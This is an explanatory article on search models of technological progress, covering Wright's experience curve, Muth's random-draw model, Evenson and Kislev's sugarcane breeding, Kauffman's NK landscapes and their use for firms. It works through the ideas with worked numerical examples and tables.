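# Rugged design landscapes and models of why technological improvement slows

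## Why each further improvement takes more trials

Rugged design landscapes are mathematical models of invention in which a technology is a set of parts that affect one another. An inventor tries changes to the arrangement of those parts and keeps the ones that help. A change that improves one part may make others worse, and the better the current arrangement is, the fewer changes improve it. Economists, biologists and physicists have worked on such models since the 1970s, largely to explain why technologies keep improving but each improvement takes more attempts than the one before, a pattern engineers had noticed decades earlier.

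### Wright's finding

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that the labour per airplane fell by about 20% each time the number of airplanes doubled. His graphs, as Mishina describes them in *Learning by New Experiences*, plotted cost against each airplane's sequence number. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line. Wright had little data, although he had begun the work in 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). One of his series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40.

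Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber gives a fuller record from a single factory. The first five airframes of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took 142,837 hours of direct labour each, compared with 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina estimates that hours fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, but warns that the errors in successive months are correlated and the estimate should be treated with caution. Boeing had frozen the basic design by then and later versions differed mostly in armament, so the savings must have come mainly from changes in how the plant built the aircraft. Wright's curve fits late 1944 poorly, because hours per airframe rose again when Boeing cut production, reaching 21,357 in December, even though cumulative output was still growing.

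Researchers have since found similar lines in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) puts the typical fall in cost at between 5% and 30% per doubling, with solar panels at about 20%, like Wright's airplanes. There are exceptions, such as nuclear reactors, which have become more expensive over time worldwide. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) notes this increase but also cites evidence of successful learning in South Korea.

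Wright attributed falling aircraft costs to workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes disrupting their work, set-up time being spread over more aircraft, and tooling and standard procedures that let a factory use less skilled labour. He did not explain the savings by search, and some of them require no new ideas. Set-up time per aircraft, for example, is lower when a factory builds 200 aircraft instead of 100. Search models can therefore explain only part of the improvement the curves show.

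The models also plot costs against trials instead of output, where a trial is one changed design that somebody has proposed and evaluated. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes cumulative production as a proxy for effort, and *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) assumes one attempted change per unit produced. A different constant ratio, such as one trial for every ten units, would shift the line sideways without changing its slope. But the slope would change if the ratio drifted as output grew. If trials grew only as the square root of output, for example, costs would fall twice as steeply against trials as against output.

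### What a constant percentage per doubling implies

A performance curve is a plot of cost, or some other measure of performance, against effort. Wright's law is the hypothesis that the curve is a power law:

cost ∝ (trials)^−α

A larger improvement exponent α means faster improvement. Each doubling of effort multiplies cost by 2^−α, the progress ratio.

If α = 1/3, the progress ratio is 0.794, or about 80%, which McNerney and colleagues call a common value in the data. *An Airframe Production Function*, a study in the RAND Corporation's catalogue, refers to the "Minus One-third Curve or the Eighty Per Cent Curve". Cost is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of trials, so halving the cost takes 8 times as many trials, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many.

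Suppose a product costs $100 after 1,000 trials. It will cost $50 after 8,000, $25 after 64,000 and $12.50 after 512,000. The first halving took 7,000 trials and the last took 448,000. One more trial lowers the cost by about 0.03% on average near the 1,000th trial, but by less than 0.0001% near the 512,000th.

| Improvement exponent α | Progress ratio | Trials needed to halve cost | Trials needed for a tenfold fall |
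|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1/2 | 71% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1/3 | 79% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/4 | 84% | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.074 | 95% | about 11,700 times | over 30 trillion times |

The last row shows the slow end of the typical range, where cost falls by 5% per doubling. The difference between a progress ratio of 80% and one of 95% is larger than it looks, because at 95% cost will hardly ever halve in practice.

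### Steady progress per year

Improvement can slow per trial without slowing per year. If the cumulative number of trials grows by 10% a year and α is 1/3, cost is multiplied each year by 1.1^(−1/3), or 0.969, so it falls by 3.1% a year for as long as the growth lasts. Cost halves in about 22 years, while the cumulative number of trials grows eightfold, as in the table. In general, the yearly rate at which cost falls equals α times the yearly growth rate of cumulative trials, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale.

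Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Devendra Sahal (1979) with first pointing out the connection between Moore's law and Wright's law. Researchers in this field use "Moore's law" for a constant percentage fall in cost per year in any technology, after the trend in computer chips. Sahal observed that if cost falls this way while production grows exponentially, Wright's law follows.

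Nagy and colleagues tested the identity on 62 technologies, using data series that covered 10 to 39 years. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponent they fitted directly was close to the one they computed from the two growth rates. When they used each law to forecast costs that were already known, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law a close second.

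That near-tie makes it hard to know whether effort drives cost. Cost may fall over time for other reasons while production also grows. Lafond and colleagues also raise reverse causation, since a cheaper product sells more, which raises output. They cite work by Christopher Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though patenting, the measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. This is evidence against treating every performance curve as a record of effort.

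The two laws make different predictions once growth in effort slows. If a laboratory makes 1,000 trials every year, its eleventh year adds 10% to the total, and under Wright's law cost falls by 3.1%. Its fifty-first year adds 2%, and cost falls by 0.7%. Solar power may soon provide a real test. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. For 2050 they forecast a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour if Moore's law holds, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment.

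### Rarer, smaller or none

People who say a technology is slowing down may mean that improvements are becoming rarer, that they are becoming smaller, or that they have stopped. A technology can show one of these without the others.

In the simplest search model, due to the economist John Muth, improvements only become rarer. The inventor draws new proposals at random, and the cheaper the present design, the less likely a draw is to beat it. But a draw that does beat it cuts the cost by the same percentage on average, early or late. McNerney and colleagues point out that these two facts together are enough to give a power law. (In dollars the savings do shrink, of course. Halving $100 saves $50 and halving $10 saves $5.)

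Improvements in onshore wind power have become smaller in percentage terms too. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all. A 4% saving on turbines cuts the total investment by 2% when turbines make up half of it, but by only 0.4% when they make up a tenth. The total cost therefore approaches a floor, forecast at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

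Whether improvement ever stops altogether is an old dispute. In Colasuonno's survey, a French analyst, P. Guibert, and a Boeing study both concluded that the curve flattens out after enough units. On the other side, Armen Alchian, at RAND, found no end to the decline in his aircraft data, but added that he could not say what would happen at much larger outputs. Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* predicts an eventual end. The question is hard to settle by observation. With α = 1/3 and trials at a steady pace, a firm that halves its cost between year 1 and year 8 has to wait until year 64 for the next halving. If the savings come in a few large steps, costs will seem to have stopped falling for much of that time.

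### Searching for a better bicycle

In these models, a component is any part of a product, or any step of a process, that someone can change. A bicycle, for example, might have six components: frame, fork, wheels, tyres, brakes and gears. If each comes in ten versions, there are a million possible bicycles. Each is a design, meaning one complete way of making the product, with one version chosen for each component. A way of running a factory also counts as a design, so the models apply to B-17 production too.

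A design landscape assigns each design a performance value and specifies which designs are neighbours, meaning one change apart. Each bicycle has 54 neighbours, since any of six components can switch to any of nine other versions. Better designs stand higher, so in a landscape of costs the cheap designs are the hills. The geneticist Sewall Wright, brother of the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, introduced the idea in 1932 to think about evolution.

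In local search, a builder changes one component of a bicycle, rides it, and keeps the change if the bicycle is better. On a poor bicycle, 27 of the 54 possible changes might help, so every second trial succeeds on average. Later, when perhaps two of them help, the builder needs about 27 trials for one success. This slowdown comes from the shrinking number of helpful changes and does not depend on any law of physics.

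The builder may eventually find that none of the 54 changes helps. The design is then at a local peak, where no single change improves it, though some distant design may be better. Bicycle brakes are an example. A rim brake squeezes the rim of the wheel, while a disc brake grips a metal disc at the hub and needs wheels that can carry the disc and a frame and fork with the right mounts. On a bicycle made for rim brakes, switching only to disc brakes leaves it unable to stop, and switching only the wheels adds weight. Changing the brakes, wheels, frame and fork together produces a bicycle that stops better in the rain, but local search never reaches that combination because every first step toward it makes the bicycle worse.

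A trial that changes many components at once is called a long jump. It can escape a local peak, but there are many long jumps to choose from. Any given bicycle has 54 designs one change away and 98,415 designs four changes away. Most of the designs four changes away are bad, so a builder who picks one at random will usually waste the trial.

Interactions between components make a landscape rugged, meaning full of local peaks. If the six components did not interact, the builder could choose each one separately and find the best of the million bicycles in 54 trials. If every change altered how everything else worked, a design's quality could not be predicted from that of its neighbours, and there might be no better method than trying all million. Real products lie somewhere between these extremes. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, the best known of the landscape models, has a parameter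 that sets how much the components interact. Wind power may be an example of such interaction. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that manufacturers have cut turbine costs largely by building bigger turbines, and that bigger turbines are harder to install.

### Physical limits, and what a curve can reveal

This kind of slowing comes from the structure of the search, and physical limits on performance are a separate cause. No brake can stop a bicycle in less distance than the tyres' grip on the road allows, so a builder who has reached that distance gains nothing from further trials of the brake, however well chosen. A builder on a local peak also sees progress stop, but a better bicycle exists and the right trial would find it.

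The performance curve is not enough to distinguish between the search models, and it may not even show that anyone is searching. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the familiar shapes from a model without designs. A learner meets situations at random and masters each one on meeting it. If all situations are equally common, the share still unmastered falls exponentially. If a few are common and many others are rare, it falls as a power law, because after a while only the rare ones are left to learn. Novikov concludes that quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so we cannot infer from the shape what goes on inside the learner. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence for the search models. The evidence would be stronger if the models could also predict which technologies improve quickly and which slowly.

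## Search as random draws from a fixed pool, 1976 to 1986

In the simplest search model, each trial is a random draw from a fixed pool of possible designs, and the searcher keeps a draw only if it beats the best one so far. Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) described crop breeding this way, and in 1986 John Muth applied the same idea to factory costs.

### Sugarcane in Barbados

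Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev got the idea from the history of sugarcane. A cane plant grown from a cutting is a copy of its parent, so growers long had almost no variation to select from. Once breeders learned to make cane flower and set seed, they could raise thousands of seedlings, each a new genetic combination, then pick the best few and multiply those by cuttings.

A breeding station in Barbados raised seedlings from random crosses between 1880 and 1939. It released ten important commercial varieties from 1902 to 1912 but only one from 1914 to 1928. By 1939 it had released one more, along with three minor ones. In 1929 the station also began crossing parents chosen for particular traits, which produced 14 important varieties in ten years. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. Over the same decade, the random crosses took 13,000 seedlings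 per successful variety.

Evenson and Kislev concluded that returns diminish while breeders draw from one pool and recover when they move to a new one. Their evidence comes from one crop at one station, and a count of varieties does not show how much better each one was. But the contrast between 13,000 seedlings and 1,800, at the same place and time, is hard to explain by worse staff or weather.

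They used "applied research" for drawing from a given pool and "basic research" for work that improves the pool. Basic research can raise the pool's average, widen its spread or open a new pool. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines widened the spread of one pool by collecting 15,000 rice varieties, which gave breeders more unusual plants to draw on.

### When searching stops paying

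Evenson and Kislev's main example is a pool with an exponential distribution, in which high yields become steadily rarer. Suppose cane yields in such a pool exceed some minimum by 10 tonnes per hectare on average. The best of n trials then exceeds the minimum by an average of

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) tonnes.

This comes to 29 tonnes after 10 trials, 52 after 100 and 75 after 1,000. The thousandth trial adds an average of 10 kilograms.

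A sensible breeder stops when the expected gain, added up over future harvests, no longer covers the cost of another trial. Without basic research, yields then stay where they are for good. Evenson and Kislev call such a pool technologically exhausted, and they insist that exhaustion is an economic condition. Better plants remain in the pool, and breeders would resume searching if trials became cheaper. A lower interest rate also encourages search, because the gains from a better variety arrive over many years.

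Steady basic research changes the outcome. Suppose it raises every yield in the pool by 1 tonne a year, while breeders make one trial a year. The larger the margin between their best variety and the pool's minimum, the less often trials succeed, so a large margin shrinks and a small one grows until it settles at about 23 tonnes. From then on, yields in the field also rise by 1 tonne a year. Doubling the number of trials would widen the margin to about 30 tonnes, but yields would then return to the same growth of 1 tonne a year. In the long run, applied research determines the level of yields but not their growth rate, which depends on basic research. Samuel Kortum later built a model of economic growth around a pool that research keeps improving.

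### Muth's power law

In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth used random draws to explain the falling costs that Wright had observed. He assumed that the draws came from a "fixed population of technological possibilities", with no basic research to improve it.

The easiest case is a pool in which all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. One draw costs more than x with probability 1 − x, so all t draws cost more than x with probability (1 − x)^t. Adding up this probability over all values of x gives the expected lowest cost:

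expected best cost = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)^t dx = 1/(1 + t)

The expected best cost is 0.5 after one trial, 0.1 after 9 and 0.01 after 99. The formula can also be explained without calculus. If t points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, they cut it into t + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the lowest cost is the length of the piece next to 0. Stigler had already given the same formula in *The Economics of Information* (1961) for a shopper who asks several sellers for their prices and buys from the cheapest. Evenson and Kislev credit Stigler's article as their inspiration.

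After many trials, 1/(1 + t) is almost the same as 1/t, which is a power law with an improvement exponent of 1, so each doubling of trials halves the cost.

McNerney and colleagues argue that improvements become rarer but not smaller in percentage terms, and the same reasoning gives the same power law here. If the present design costs c, a new draw beats it with probability c, and a winning draw costs c/2 on average. At a cost of 0.1, the searcher waits an average of 10 trials for a success, which lowers the cost to about 0.05. The next success takes about 20 trials, and the one after that about 40. Cost therefore falls exponentially with the number of successes, while the wait for each success grows exponentially.

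In this argument cost falls by c × c/2, or c²/2, per trial on average. If c follows that rule exactly, it approaches 2/t, which has the right power of t but is twice the correct cost. The error comes from treating every searcher as if they had the average cost. Costs vary with luck, and searchers whose designs are still expensive improve so quickly that they bring the average down faster than the rule predicts.

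### Pools in which cheap designs are rarer

A cost that halves with every doubling falls much faster than Wright's 20%. The model gives slower progress if very cheap designs are rarer. Suppose that, at low costs, the share of draws cheaper than c is proportional to c^γ. The exponent γ is the component difficulty, and Muth's model treats the whole design as a single component. Halving the cost makes the next success half as likely when γ is 1 and one-eighth as likely when γ is 3.

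After t trials, the best cost is roughly the level that one draw in t would beat. So c^γ is roughly 1/t, which means

cost ∝ t^(−1/γ), or α = 1/γ.

The table shows three pools in which the share of draws cheaper than c is exactly c^γ.

| Component difficulty γ | Draws cheaper than 0.1 | Draws cheaper than 0.05 | Improvement exponent α | Progress ratio | Expected best cost after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
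| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.25% | 1/2 | 71% | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0125% | 1/3 | 79% | 0.089 |

A component difficulty (γ) of 3 reproduces Wright's curve. For a technology whose cost falls by only 5% per doubling, γ would have to be about 13.5. A draw costing less than half as much as the present design would then be more than 10,000 times rarer than a draw that was cheaper by any amount.

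These values come from working backwards from the performance curve. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is hard to measure independently and that it depends on both the inventors' skill and the problem's difficulty. Muth's model can explain why a curve is a power law, but unless someone measures γ separately, it cannot explain why airplanes improved faster than another product.

### Counting the improvements

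A record is a trial that beats every earlier trial. The first trial is always a record. The second has a 1/2 chance of being one, and trial number k has a 1/k chance, because each of the k draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records in t trials is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≈ ln t + 0.58.

On average, 10 trials produce 2.9 records, 1,000 produce 7.5 and a million produce 14.4. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) explains that these averages are the same for every continuous distribution, as long as the draws are independent and come from the same pool.

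The size of a record does depend on the pool, as *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) also points out. When γ is 1, a record cuts the cost by 50% on average, and when γ is 3, by 25%. In the sugarcane example with exponential yields, each record after the first adds an average of 10 tonnes, however high the yield is.

So two firms that have each made 1,000 trials should expect the same number of improvements, even if one has a much harder problem, though that firm's improvements will be smaller. A higher γ makes success less likely at any given cost. But the firm with the higher γ will also have reached a higher cost, which is easier to beat, and the two effects cancel exactly.

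The count can also be compared roughly with the Barbados figures. The crosses with chosen parents produced the first five varieties from about 9,000 seedlings and the next nine from 24,300. If a variety had to beat every earlier seedling, the model would predict nearly ten records among the first 9,000 seedlings and only one or two among the next 24,300. The real slowdown was much milder, so the sugarcane history supports diminishing returns in general but does not fit the formula. A variety may be worth releasing because it suits a particular soil, even if another yields more elsewhere, and the breeders may have been improving the pool by crossing better parents.

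### What Muth's theory explains

Muth lists three other features of real performance curves that agree with the theory, besides the power law itself.

Improvement is slower at the start than the later power law would predict. In the simplest pool, going from one trial to two lowers the expected cost by a third, from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas going from 100 to 200 lowers it by almost half. The effect is stronger if the firm begins with a reasonably good design. If that design has a cost of 0.1, the expected cost falls by only 5% between the first trial and the second, because most early draws are worse than what the firm already has.

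Improvements are also irregular. The smooth formulas describe the average over many searchers, but one firm's cost stays flat until the next record and then drops. After 1,000 trials, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will bring no record, and a 10% chance that the next 9,000 will bring none. Godrèche and colleagues show that in an endless series of trials, the average wait for the next record is infinite because a few waits are extremely long.

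Finally, cost reduction eventually ceases. The general formula for Muth's model, which Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, includes a lowest possible cost x₀:

expected best cost = x₀ + Γ(1 + 1/γ) × (bt)^(−1/γ)

Here b describes how common designs near the lowest cost are. The factor Γ(1 + 1/γ), a value of the gamma function, lies between 0.88 and 1 when γ is at least 1. Only the part of the cost above x₀, the lowest possible cost, follows a power law. If a product costs $100, x₀ is $20 and γ is 3, each eightfold increase in the number of trials halves the part above $20, so the cost falls to $60, then $40, then $30. If the lowest possible cost were zero, the same three increases would bring the cost down to $12.50.

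Muth complained that earlier theories either disagreed with the main facts or "assume precisely what they attempt to explain". A theory that assumes each doubling of output cuts cost by a fixed percentage does not explain Wright's law. Muth's theory is better because it starts from random draws from a pool, although the pool must have the right shape at its low-cost end. McNerney and colleagues point out that many smooth distributions do. Still, the pool's shape is hard to check because nobody can inspect every possible way to build an airplane.

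The theory also works only if the searcher remembers the best design so far. Yin and colleagues studied 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, along with records of startups and terrorist attacks. Applicants who eventually won a grant did no better on their first failed attempt than those who eventually gave up, but they did better from the second attempt on, while the others did not improve. Yin and colleagues argue that search models like Muth's cannot explain this difference, because in those models everyone who keeps trying improves. In their own model, people who draw on too few of their past attempts make no lasting progress.

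### A pool has no neighbours

Later work on design landscapes drops two of Muth's assumptions. One is that the present design does not guide the next trial. A searcher who has just found an excellent design draws from the same pool as a beginner and has no reason to look near that design. McNerney and colleagues keep this assumption in their own model but concede that an intelligent designer should do better by using knowledge of science and of past designs. Evenson and Kislev expected their main conclusions to hold even if searchers were more adaptive. They cited Michael Rothschild's finding that shoppers who learn the range of prices as they search often behave much like shoppers who know it from the start. That finding concerns learning what the pool contains, which is different from using a good design as the starting point for the next one.

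Muth also assumes that a design has no parts. The searcher sees one cost for the whole bicycle, so if a draw has superb brakes and a terrible frame, the searcher throws away both. A real builder would take the brakes off and try them on the current bicycle. A model that allows this needs a design landscape instead of a pool, and must describe how well the new brakes work with the old frame.

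## The NK model and its use for technology, 1987 to 2004

The NK model generates design landscapes in which the value of each component depends on some of the others. In this model, unlike in Muth's pool, a builder can try new brakes on an old frame and see how the combination performs. The model assigns performance values at random because nobody knows how every part of a real product affects every other part.

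Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study genes that affect one another. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (1987), his earlier paper with the ecologist Simon Levin, mostly studied an extreme case in which a design's performance is unrelated to that of its neighbours. The NK model added a way to vary the amount of interaction, and in the 1990s researchers in management and economics began to use it for firms.

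### Three components and eight designs

An NK landscape has N components, usually with two settings each, 0 and 1. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, defines the performance of a design as the average of its components' contributions:

performance = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Each contribution is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the component's own setting and the settings of K other components. The modeller therefore fills a table with 2^(K+1) random numbers for each component. When N is 100 and K is 5, 6,400 random numbers determine the performance of about 10^30 designs. K can be anything from 0 to N − 1, and the ratio K/N is the interaction share κ.

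A case with N = 3 and K = 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose component 1 depends on component 2, component 2 on component 3, and component 3 on component 1. In the table below, the first digit is the component's own setting and the second is the setting of the component it depends on.

| Settings | Component 1 (depends on 2) | Component 2 (depends on 3) | Component 3 (depends on 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
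| 00 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In design 100, component 1 has setting 1 and the other two have setting 0. Component 1 contributes 0.3, component 2 0.6 and component 3 0.4, for a total of 1.3. Dividing by three would give the average but would not change the ranking.

| Design | Total | Better designs one change away |
|---|---|---|
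| 000 | 2.0 | none |
| 001 | 1.3 | 000, 101 |
| 010 | 0.9 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 1.2 | 001, 111 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 101 | 1.4 | 111 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 111 |
| 111 | 2.5 | none |

Both 000 and 111 are local peaks. The only design better than 000 is 111, so a searcher at 000 has to change all three components at once to improve. Changing component 1 alone lowers its own contribution from 0.9 to 0.3 and component 3's from 0.5 to 0.4.

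Biologists use the term "adaptive walk" for a local search that moves from one better design to the next. Where it ends depends on where it starts and on how the searcher chooses among helpful changes. From 100, two of the three helpful changes lead to 111 and the other leads to 000. A searcher who starts at a random design and picks helpful changes at random reaches 111 about 69% of the time. A greedy searcher, who always takes the best change, reaches 111 only 50% of the time, because from 100 the best immediate change leads to 000.

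### When every component affects every other

If K = N − 1, changing any component redraws every component's contribution. Each design's performance is then independent of its neighbours', as in Muth's pool, but a local searcher can draw only from the designs one change away.

Kauffman and Levin's count of local peaks needs only one step. A design with D neighbours is a local peak if it is the best of D + 1 random values, which has probability 1/(D + 1). With two settings per component, D equals N, so the expected number of local peaks is

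2^N / (N + 1).

This gives 93 peaks for 10 components, about 50,000 for 20 and more than 10^28 for 100. If the searcher can change either one or two components per trial, the number for 20 components falls to about 5,000.

Walks on these landscapes are short. Suppose a searcher starts at the worst design, where all D changes help, and takes the first helpful change found. On average the new design lies halfway up the ranking, so half of its neighbours are better. After another step a quarter are better, then an eighth, until fewer than one better neighbour remains. From this halving, Kauffman and Levin derived an upper bound of about log₂(D − 1) steps on the average length of a walk.

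Their example is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids with 20 possibilities at each position. A peptide of 10 amino acids has 190 neighbours, and the bound is 7 to 8 steps. One of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, but the bound is only 11 steps. The waits between improvements double from 1 trial to 2, then 4, and so on. Their sum, calculated as in Altenberg, is roughly the number of neighbours, so 11 steps take about 1,900 trials, and the last step takes about half of them.

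The average walk is shorter than the bound because some lucky steps leave almost no better designs ahead, and these shorten walks by more than unlucky steps lengthen them. The halving argument doesn't account for this because it treats every step as average. For components with two settings, Altenberg gives an average of about ln(N − 1) steps, or 7.5 when N is 1,900.

Greedy walks, which move to the best neighbour at each step, take fewer than two steps on average, because the best of 1,900 neighbours has about a 37% chance of being a local peak. But finding that neighbour means trying all 1,900, so a greedy search may not need fewer trials overall, even though it takes fewer steps.

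Most peaks are also out of reach from any one starting point. Kauffman and Levin considered peptides of 64 amino acids, for which a fully random landscape has about 10^80 local peaks. Uphill walks from the worst peptide can reach fewer than 10^18 of them.

Kauffman and Levin compared the theory with how the immune system improves antibodies by mutation. The relevant part of an antibody gene has about 1,000 neighbours, which implies at most about 10 improvements, and most studies had found 6 to 8 changes. Kauffman and Levin urged caution because biologists had rarely observed the intermediate antibodies and some had counted up to 30 mutations. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) reports that more recent measurements have shown fully random landscapes to be too rugged to represent real biological ones. A small change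 to a protein or a bicycle usually leaves most of its properties intact.

### The law of long jumps

A long jump can avoid local peaks, but the searcher gives up the advantage of starting from a good design. Kauffman and Levin compared long jumps to travel in the Alps. Someone who moves one metre stays at nearly the same altitude, while someone who moves 50 kilometres could end up at almost any altitude. If a jump is long enough, the performance of the new design is unrelated to that of the old one, even on a landscape where neighbours are similar.

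They considered a population of searchers who all start from the same design. In each generation, every searcher makes one long jump, and the whole population then moves to the best design found, if it is an improvement. After G generations, the cumulative number of improvements S is approximately

S = log₂ G + 1 for a large population, and
S = log₂ G for a single searcher.

A single searcher with an average design waits 2 trials for the first improvement, then 4, then 8. A large population improves in each of its first two generations, then waits an expected 1.5 generations for the next improvement, then 3, then 6. In both cases, doubling the number of trials or generations brings one more improvement.

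Population size hardly affects this count, but it does affect performance. The best of 1,000 jumps in the first generation is in about the top 0.1% of designs, a level that a single searcher reaches only after about 1,000 trials.

The law gives too many improvements, for the same reason that the bound on walks is too high. Long jumps amount to independent draws from a fixed pool, so the formula for records gives the exact number. A single searcher who starts with a random design makes an average of 6.5 improvements in 1,000 trials, whereas the law gives 10. Each doubling of the number of trials adds about 0.69 improvements, instead of the 1 that the law gives.

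Kauffman and Levin's own simulations fall between the two. They tested long jumps on a 100-city travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour of all the cities. They found about 0.8 improvements per doubling and noted that their method should slightly overestimate the number. In simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes, the results were closer to the law.

They also tried shorter jumps on the travelling salesman problem. Searchers who swapped one pair of cities at a time improved quickly, then got stuck after about 60 steps. Those who made two or three changes per trial kept improving. Searchers who made four improved more slowly than those who made three, and long jumps were slower still. Kauffman and Levin argued that long jumps do worse because they ignore what a searcher has gained by finding a good hill.

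They concluded that a population able to make changes of every size should go through three phases. Long jumps work best at first, because half of all distant designs are better than an average one and some are much better. Once successful long jumps take too long to find, small changes take over and the population climbs the nearest hill. At the top, it has to wait for a long jump that lands high on another hill. They suggested that technologies develop in the same way, and gave the bicycle as an example. Radical improvements were easy to think of soon after the first crude bicycle, but later even minor ones became hard to find.

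### How K changes the landscape

Between the extremes, K determines how similar neighbouring designs are in performance. Changing one component redraws its own contribution and, on average, the contributions of K others. The correlation between the performance of neighbouring designs is therefore 1 − (K + 1)/N.

When K is 0, each component has a better setting whatever the others are. The landscape has a single peak, and a searcher who starts at a random design needs N/2 improvements on average to reach it. When K is large, Altenberg gives the average height of the local peaks as approximately

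μ + σ √(2 ln(K + 1) / (K + 1)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one random contribution. For contributions spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.29. The table applies the formula to landscapes with 100 components, except in the row for K = 0, where the exact answer is 2/3.

| K | Interaction share κ | Correlation between neighbours | Average height of local peaks |
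|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.59 |

Peaks are higher with some interaction than with none because each component has more possible contributions. When K is 0, each component has two, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. When K is 1, each has four, and the largest of four averages 4/5. The components cannot all have their largest contribution, because they share settings, but with few interactions a design can come close. In the three-component example, the largest contributions add up to 2.6, and those of design 111 add up to 2.5.

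Further interaction makes the conflicts worse, and local search stops at lower and lower peaks. But Hovhannisian (2004), in *Modeling Directed Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes*, points out that although more complex problems have worse average solutions, their best solutions are better. With 100 components and full interaction, the best design has a performance of about 0.8, while a typical local peak is at 0.59. So a product with many interactions may have more room for improvement than a simple one, even though it is harder to improve by small steps.

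Altenberg cites proofs that finding the best design is NP-complete once each component depends on two others chosen at random. In practice, this means that no known method is fast in every case.

### The complexity catastrophe

Kauffman called the fall of attainable peaks towards the average of all designs a "complexity catastrophe". On a fully random landscape, the peaks also fall closer to the average as the number of components grows. By Altenberg's formula, local peaks average 0.59 with 100 components and 0.53 with 1,000, compared with 0.5 for a design chosen at random.

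This happens because performance is an average, so high and low contributions mostly cancel when there are many components. The standard deviation across designs is 0.029 with 100 components and 0.0029 with 10,000. With 10,000 components the searcher has 100 times as many neighbours to choose from, but the best of 10,000 draws is only about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. That gain is much too small to make up for the narrower spread.

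Kauffman and Levin found the same decline with long jumps in their simulated gene networks. They measured performance as the share of genes that matched a target pattern, so an unselected network scored about 0.5. After 100 generations, the average score was 0.88 for networks of 20 genes, 0.77 for networks of 50 and 0.67 for networks of 100.

It is doubtful that the complexity catastrophe applies to technology. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, showed that the catastrophe follows from the model's mathematical assumptions, and that relaxing any one of them weakens or removes it. Measuring performance as an average rather than a total greatly affects the result. A product with 1,000 components averaging 0.53 has a total of 530, while one with 100 components averaging 0.59 has a total of 59. If the additional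 components add functions that customers want, the larger product may be far more valuable.

Engineers also do not connect parts at random. Altenberg describes an earlier simulation in which he built designs one component at a time and kept a new component only if it raised performance. The resulting peaks were several standard deviations higher than those of random landscapes with the same pattern of interactions. As performance rose, the components he kept were increasingly those that affected few functions.

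The pattern of interactions matters as well as their number. Hwang and colleagues review work that found clear differences between patterns in both the number of local peaks and the paths that lead to them. Kauffman had earlier concluded from simulations that the length of walks hardly depends on which components interact. Suppose 12 components with K = 2 form four separate groups of three and interact only within their group. A searcher can find the best of the 4,096 designs in 32 trials by trying all eight versions of each group separately. If the same number of interactions ran between randomly chosen components, this shortcut would usually not work.

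### Firms that start in different places

Daniel Levinthal brought the model into the study of organisations. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997), the components are features of a firm, and their effects on its performance interact. Firms improve by local search, and those that perform badly are more likely to fail.

When the landscape has many peaks, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the firm finds. In the three-component example, a greedy firm that begins at 001, 010 or 100 ends at 000, and one that begins at 011, 101 or 110 ends at 111. Two firms in the same market can therefore remain different, with one permanently worse, even if both take every improvement they find. This can happen even when their managers are equally able and their customers are alike.

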